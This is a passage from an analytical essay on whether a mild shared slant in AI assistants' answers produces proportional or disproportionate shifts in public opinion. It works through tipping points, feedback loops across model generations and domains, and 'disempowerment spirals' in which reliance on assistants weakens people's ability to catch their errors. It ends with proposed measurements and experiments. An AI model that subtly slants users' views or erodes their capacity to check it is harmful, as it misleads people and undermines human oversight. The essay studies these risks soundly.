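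Some populations may already have two stable states. In the example from the section on abrupt individual decisions, J is 5, s is 1 and adoption rests at 14.5 per cent. A bias with a direct effect of 0.8 points raises adoption to about 17 per cent, close to the proportional forecast, but a direct effect of about 2 points tips it to nearly 90 per cent. A bias that seems mild can therefore be large relative to the distance from a critical level, and the response to the first 0.8 points would give little warning of the jump.

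### Loops that join up

Models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote or influenced, so a slant can feed back into later models. If each new model inherits 30 per cent of its predecessor's slant and the rest of its training adds 2 points, the slant levels off at about 2.9 points, because the loop's gain of 0.3 is well below 1. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loop could be important but do not measure it.

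A more serious possibility is that several weak loops combine into a strong one. Suppose that one unit of change in the economy, in culture or in politics causes another 0.4 units in the same domain. Someone studying one domain alone would find that the total change is about 1.7 times the initial change. But if each unit also causes 0.3 units in each of the other two domains, a unit of change in all three causes 1 further unit in each (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3). The change then never dies out, even though no single loop is close to the critical gain.

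This may be the most persuasive reading of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, and it makes their disagreement with Jedlička more precise. If opposition to AI removed 0.2 units in every domain for each unit of change, the combined gain would drop from 1 to 0.8, and the multiplier would be a finite 5. The dispute depends on whether the reinforcing effects outweigh the resisting ones. Nobody has estimated either total, and most studies that measure social multipliers cover one kind of behaviour, so they would miss effects that cross between domains.

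### When nobody pushes back

People push back against changes they can see. Jedlička points to unions in creative industries, which have gone on strike over AI and demanded rules to protect their members. A 2-point slant in an assistant's answers is much harder to notice, so it would probably meet less resistance.

An unnoticed slant would do more harm, but its effect would still be proportional to its size. If people corrected only a tenth of the accumulated shift each year instead of a fifth, a yearly push of 0.8 points would produce a shift that levels off at 8 points instead of 4. At either rate of correction, doubling the yearly push would double the final shift.

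Proportionality fails if the shift weakens people's ability to correct it. *Disempowerment spirals* defines a loop of this kind, in which an ongoing threat reduces an actor's capacity to respond to it. With AI this could happen if journalists, teachers and regulators all came to check claims with the same assistants whose errors they were supposed to catch. Suppose the yearly correction removes a fifth of the accumulated shift at first, and this fraction falls linearly as the shift grows, reaching zero at 20 points. A yearly push of 0.4 points then produces a shift that settles at about 2.3 points, and a push of 0.8 produces one that settles at about 5.5. If the push is above 1.0 point a year, the shift keeps growing. Weakening correction thus creates a tipping point even without imitation.

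Narayanan and Kapoor favour building resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and their later guide extends this advice to diffuse risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they say they don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and that governments have so far invested too little in resilience. By their account, people's ability to correct an AI bias therefore depends on decisions that governments have yet to make.

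### Millions of starting points

An AI assistant influences its users more like a broadcaster than like a peer in Watts and Dodds's simulations. It reaches each person directly, so its bias doesn't have to spread from friend to friend, and the evidence that most online cascades die out after a step or two offers little reassurance. But influence that doesn't depend on imitation is also the kind most likely to have proportional effects.

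A shared AI bias can also persuade many people at once, so a large cascade of imitation can become likely even if each person is extremely unlikely to start one. In a town of 10,000 people, a direct effect of 0.8 percentage points means 80 converts. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a very large cascade, the chance that at least one did would be about 8 per cent. In a city of a million, with 8,000 converts, it would be almost certain.

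A mild shared bias can have a disproportionate effect only in networks that allow large cascades. Television and advertising have reached millions of people at once for decades, yet most of what they promote does not spread through most of the population. Such networks may therefore be uncommon, at least for products and opinions that people can easily take up or ignore. They may be more common among AI agents, especially in groups that run copies of a single model.

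### A default and how to test it

By default, it is reasonable to expect a mild shared bias to have a roughly proportional effect on society, with a multiplier of 1 to 3. Any settled population responds roughly this way to a small enough push. Someone who expects a disproportionate effect should be able to explain which part of this reasoning fails for the question at hand.

The default expectation of proportional effects is weakest for questions where people gain by matching one another, where opinion is evenly divided and where people's thresholds are close together. It should also be abandoned if evidence shows that AI is making people more alike, that several feedback loops reinforce one another or that correction is getting weaker. Wider use of AI could bring these conditions about even if they don't hold today, so the default needs regular checking. Some of the checks are fairly simple.

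| What to measure | Sign of a proportional effect | Sign of a disproportionate effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in whole groups when the bias doubles | It roughly doubles | It much more than doubles |
| Spread of opinions among heavy and light users of AI | Similar trends in both | Heavy users become more alike |
| Opinion after developers remove a slant | It drifts back | It stays or keeps moving |
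| Slant in successive models | It levels off | It grows with each generation |
| Share of AI errors that people catch | Steady as use rises | It falls as use rises |

The most direct test would be for researchers to randomly assign whole towns, schools or workplaces to assistants with slants of different sizes, and compare the effect on groups with the effect on individuals. Deliberately slanting people's political information would be hard to justify, but companies could reduce an existing slant by different amounts in different places. That would improve the advice people got and still show whether the effect was proportional to the change in slant.

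Such an experiment would need about 61,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, and more if researchers assigned whole towns rather than individuals. With 2,600 people in total, about as many as in the largest study of slanted autocomplete, they could reliably detect only shifts of about 5.5 points or more. Academic experiments of this size therefore provide little evidence about mild biases. The companies that run the most popular assistants have enough users to measure effects this small.
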